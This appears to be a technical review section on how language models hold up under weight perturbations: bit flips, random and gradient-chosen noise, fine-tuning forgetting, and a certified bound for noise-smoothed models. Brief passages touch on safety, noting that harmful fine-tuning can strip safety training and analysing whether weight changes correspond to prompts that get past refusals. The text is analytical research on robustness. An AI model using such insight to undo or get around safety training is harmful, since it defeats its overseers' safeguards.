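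### One corrupted bit

The float16 format stores a number with one bit for its sign, five for its exponent and ten for its fraction. For a weight of 0.01, flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the value by less than 0.00001, while flipping the top exponent bit multiplies it by 65,536, to about 655.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, simulated such faults in three language models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights. They flipped one bit of one weight per trial and tested the models on 13 tasks. The next table shows the three models' average accuracy on four of these tasks when the fault starts while the model is reading the prompt.

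| Task | No fault | One flipped bit |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC) | 76.3% | 74.9% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 83.7% | 82.1% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 61.2% | 59.3% |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 42.4% | 38.2% |

These averages combine many harmless bit flips with a few disastrous ones. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues flipped bits at chosen positions in the model's intermediate results rather than its weights. Flipping the top exponent bit reduced one model's accuracy on BoolQ to 62.8%, but accuracy was at least 80.5% for every other position.

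*Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED)* (2024) reports a similar pattern for the weights of T5, an older language model. Flipping the first exponent bit did severe damage, while flipping any of the next four did little on average. Those four bits are already 1 in about 99% of cases, so flipping one usually shrinks the weight towards zero instead of enlarging it.

The damage also depends on the number format. Bfloat16 has eight exponent bits, so flipping the top one can multiply a weight by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Huang and colleagues found that bfloat16 was the least resilient of the formats they compared and rounded integers were the most resilient. Integers limit how far one flip can move a weight, but models that use them can still fail. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports that randomly flipping bits in a model with 8-bit weights, at a rate of 3 in 10,000, raised its perplexity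 to 6,442 in the worst trial.

Sharpness is of little use for predicting the worst faults, because a Taylor expansion might describe a weight's change from 0.01 to 0.01001 but not a jump to 655. Whether the model uses the faulty weight can matter more than sharpness. Huang and colleagues also tested a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each input. A weight fault reduced its accuracy on ARC by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a related model that uses all its weights. The drop was smaller because many faults fell in weights that were not in use.

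### Random and worst-case directions in language models

In their study of basins in language models, Chen and colleagues added αδ to all of a model's weights, where δ is a list of numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian and α sets the amount of noise per weight. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model of similar size on general knowledge, maths, coding and refusal of harmful requests. They plotted benchmark scores, which count each answer as right or wrong, instead of the usual loss.

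Along random directions, the scores changed little at first and then collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B kept its maths score of 0.84 and its knowledge score of 0.76 up to α = 0.0015. Its coding score declined gradually before collapsing:

| α | 0 | 0.0015 | 0.003 | 0.0045 | 0.0055 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues describe scores inside the basin as literally unchanged, which fits the maths and knowledge results better than the coding ones.

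Chen and colleagues then compared six Qwen2.5 models. The smallest, with half a billion weights, had hardly any basin. The 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's when measured by noise per weight, and about four times as wide in total distance, because the same noise per weight adds up to a longer move in a larger model. But they did not scale the noise to the magnitude of each model's weights, so differences in magnitude could account for part of the trend.

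They also used gradients to search for the most damaging direction of the same length as the random ones. In all three models, every score had collapsed at the smallest step they plotted. The safe distance in that direction must be shorter than this step, but the plots don't show how much shorter.

### Why scores have basins and likelihoods do not

In these tests, a language model writes by repeatedly choosing the token with the highest logit. If noise in the weights lowers the correct token's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still chooses that token, so its score doesn't change, but its loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51. The score can change only once another token becomes more likely than the correct one. When Chen and colleagues plotted a benchmark based on likelihood for Qwen2.5-7B, the curve was smooth, with no basin. A basin in the scores is therefore not the same as a flat minimum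 of the loss.

Long answers can make the edge of a basin steep. In a 200-token answer, a 0.01% chance that each token ruins the answer leaves 98% of answers intact, while a 1% chance leaves only 13%.

Chen and colleagues argue that this threshold only partly explains the basins. They added noise to nine copies of Qwen2.5-7B and gave each the same harmful request. Every copy refused, though the wording of the refusals varied. Scoring by outcome treats all these replies as equally good, which widens the basin further. This example involves only one request, though.

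Small weight changes may affect answers mainly by shifting the logits. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that some random weight changes improve a model's score on a task, and that such changes are more common in larger models. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) describes recovering those gains by adding fixed random numbers to the logits instead of changing the weights.

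### What 44 successful trials can show

It may seem impossible to learn much about a space with 7 billion dimensions from a few random directions. But the number of dimensions doesn't matter if the question is what share of directions are safe. Let p be the share along which a model keeps its full score at a given noise level. If p is 0.9 or less, the chance that 44 independent random directions all pass is at most

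0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097.

If all 44 sampled directions pass, we can say with 99% confidence that more than 90% of all directions do. 43 trials would be just too few, because if exactly 90% of directions passed, the chance of all 43 trials passing would be 0.0108, which is above the 0.01 limit.

Chen and colleagues used 100,000 samples and a statistical interval that allows for some failures. They concluded that over 90% of directions preserved Qwen2.5-7B's full refusal score at a noise level of 0.01, and over 65% did at 0.02. These levels are hard to reconcile with the coding score, which had reached zero by 0.006, and elsewhere they use 0.003 as the basin's size. The statistical method is sound, but these discrepancies leave the basin's width uncertain.

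The calculation does not measure the damage from the worst direction. Even 100,000 random samples would almost certainly miss a narrow set of disastrous directions, as random slices of a loss surface would.

### Further training

Further training moves the weights in a direction that is neither random nor chosen to do harm. Watts and colleagues estimate how much a model forgets as half the squared distance its weights move, times the curvature along that direction. They trained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on computer code until they reached the same loss on the code. The loss on the original kind of text rose by about 0.5 for the model trained with AdamW but only 0.1 for the one trained with SAM.

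SAM also reduced the curvature along the fine-tuning direction, which supports this explanation. The estimate usually exceeded the actual rise in loss and became less accurate for models trained on more data. In the billion-weight model, SAM reduced forgetting by 31% after training on a maths dataset but did not reduce it after training on a music dataset.

Chen and colleagues propose that ordinary fine-tuning does no more damage than random noise, since fine-tuning is meant to improve the model. Their own measurements contradict this when both move the weights the same distance. In a model with 127 million weights, noise with a standard deviation of 0.035 raised the loss from 3.05 to 7.41. Fine-tuning on web text raised it to 8.53, even though it moved the weights only a hundredth as far.

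Resistance to noise doesn't always predict resistance to fine-tuning either. Under the same weight noise, a model trained with strong continuous dropout, which adds noise to internal signals, had a loss of 3.72, compared with 5.01 for one trained with SAM. But after both models had moved equally far during fine-tuning on code, the dropout model had the higher loss, 7.87 compared with 5.55. A model trained with Gaussian noise added to its weights did best in both tests, with a loss of 3.52 under weight noise and 5.18 after fine-tuning.

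Fine-tuning on harmful data can quickly undo a model's safety training while leaving its other abilities largely intact.

### A guarantee for a model with noisy weights

Chen and colleagues also derived a guarantee that covers every direction, including the worst one. It applies to a smoothed model, which adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its weights before answering. If its average score is p₀ and training then moves the underlying weights by a distance D, the new average is at least

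Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) − D/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The possible noisy weights form one cloud before training and another after it. If the centres of the clouds are much closer together than σ, the clouds overlap almost completely, so the average scores must be similar. The formula describes the worst possible case, in which the score drops from 1 to 0 at a flat boundary perpendicular to the move.

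With σ = 0.003 and a starting score of p₀ = 0.9, the guaranteed score is 0.83 after a move of 0.001, 0.61 after 0.003 and 0.02 after 0.01. A higher starting score helps only a little. Even with p₀ = 0.9999, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 after a move of about 0.011.

In a model with 7 billion weights, the noise has a length of about 251, some 25,000 times the guaranteed radius of 0.01 that Chen and colleagues list. It is this long because it has a small component in each of 7 billion directions. The guarantee depends on how far the noise extends in any one direction, which is typically only 0.003.

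Every measured fine-tuning run moved the weights beyond the guaranteed radius. The shortest moved them by 0.071, and a typical run on general instructions moved them by 3.14. The guarantee therefore can't explain why ordinary fine-tuning often preserves a model's abilities. It also doesn't protect the original model without noise, which can fail at one exact set of weights even if most of the surrounding weights work well.

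### From weights to prompts

Chen and colleagues extend the argument to prompts through the embedding layer, which converts each token into a list of numbers. They write a token as a vector e, with a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else, and multiply it by the layer's weight matrix W to get the embedding. As with the first layer of an image classifier, a change to W can have the same effect as a change to the input. They argue that every harmful change to W therefore has a matching harmful input, which would help explain why some prompts get around a model's safety training.

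This works only if W can produce the required change in the embedding. Chen and colleagues say that W has full column rank, but this is impossible when there are more tokens than embedding dimensions, as there usually are. The argument instead requires full row rank, which lets combinations of tokens produce any embedding.

Even then, the matching input may not be text. Suppose there are three tokens, with embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combinations of these can reach every point in the plane. If a harmful weight change moves the first token's embedding to (0.1, 0.1), the matching input is the first embedding plus a tenth of each of the others, which nobody can type. An attacker can only replace the first token with one of the other two, and both replacements might be harmless. This argument also covers only changes to the embedding layer, whereas the most damaging direction in the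 earlier experiment changed weights throughout the model.

The argument from robust weights to robust inputs is stronger than the reverse. Replacing one token with another has the same effect as changing the first token's embedding to the second's. The guarantee for the smoothed model then applies, with D² equal to the sum of the squared distances between the old and new embeddings. With σ = 0.003 and p₀ = 0.9, the guaranteed lower bound stays above one half only if D is below 0.0038. Chen and colleagues expect only a small fraction of replacements to have negligible effects, including some between tokens that differ only by a leading space.

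Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover attacks that greatly change the number of tokens or how the text divides into them. It can also fail if a word appears twice and the attacker replaces only one occurrence, because a change to the word's embedding would affect both. They infer from the formula that larger models, which have wider basins, should be harder to manipulate through prompts, but they did not measure this.
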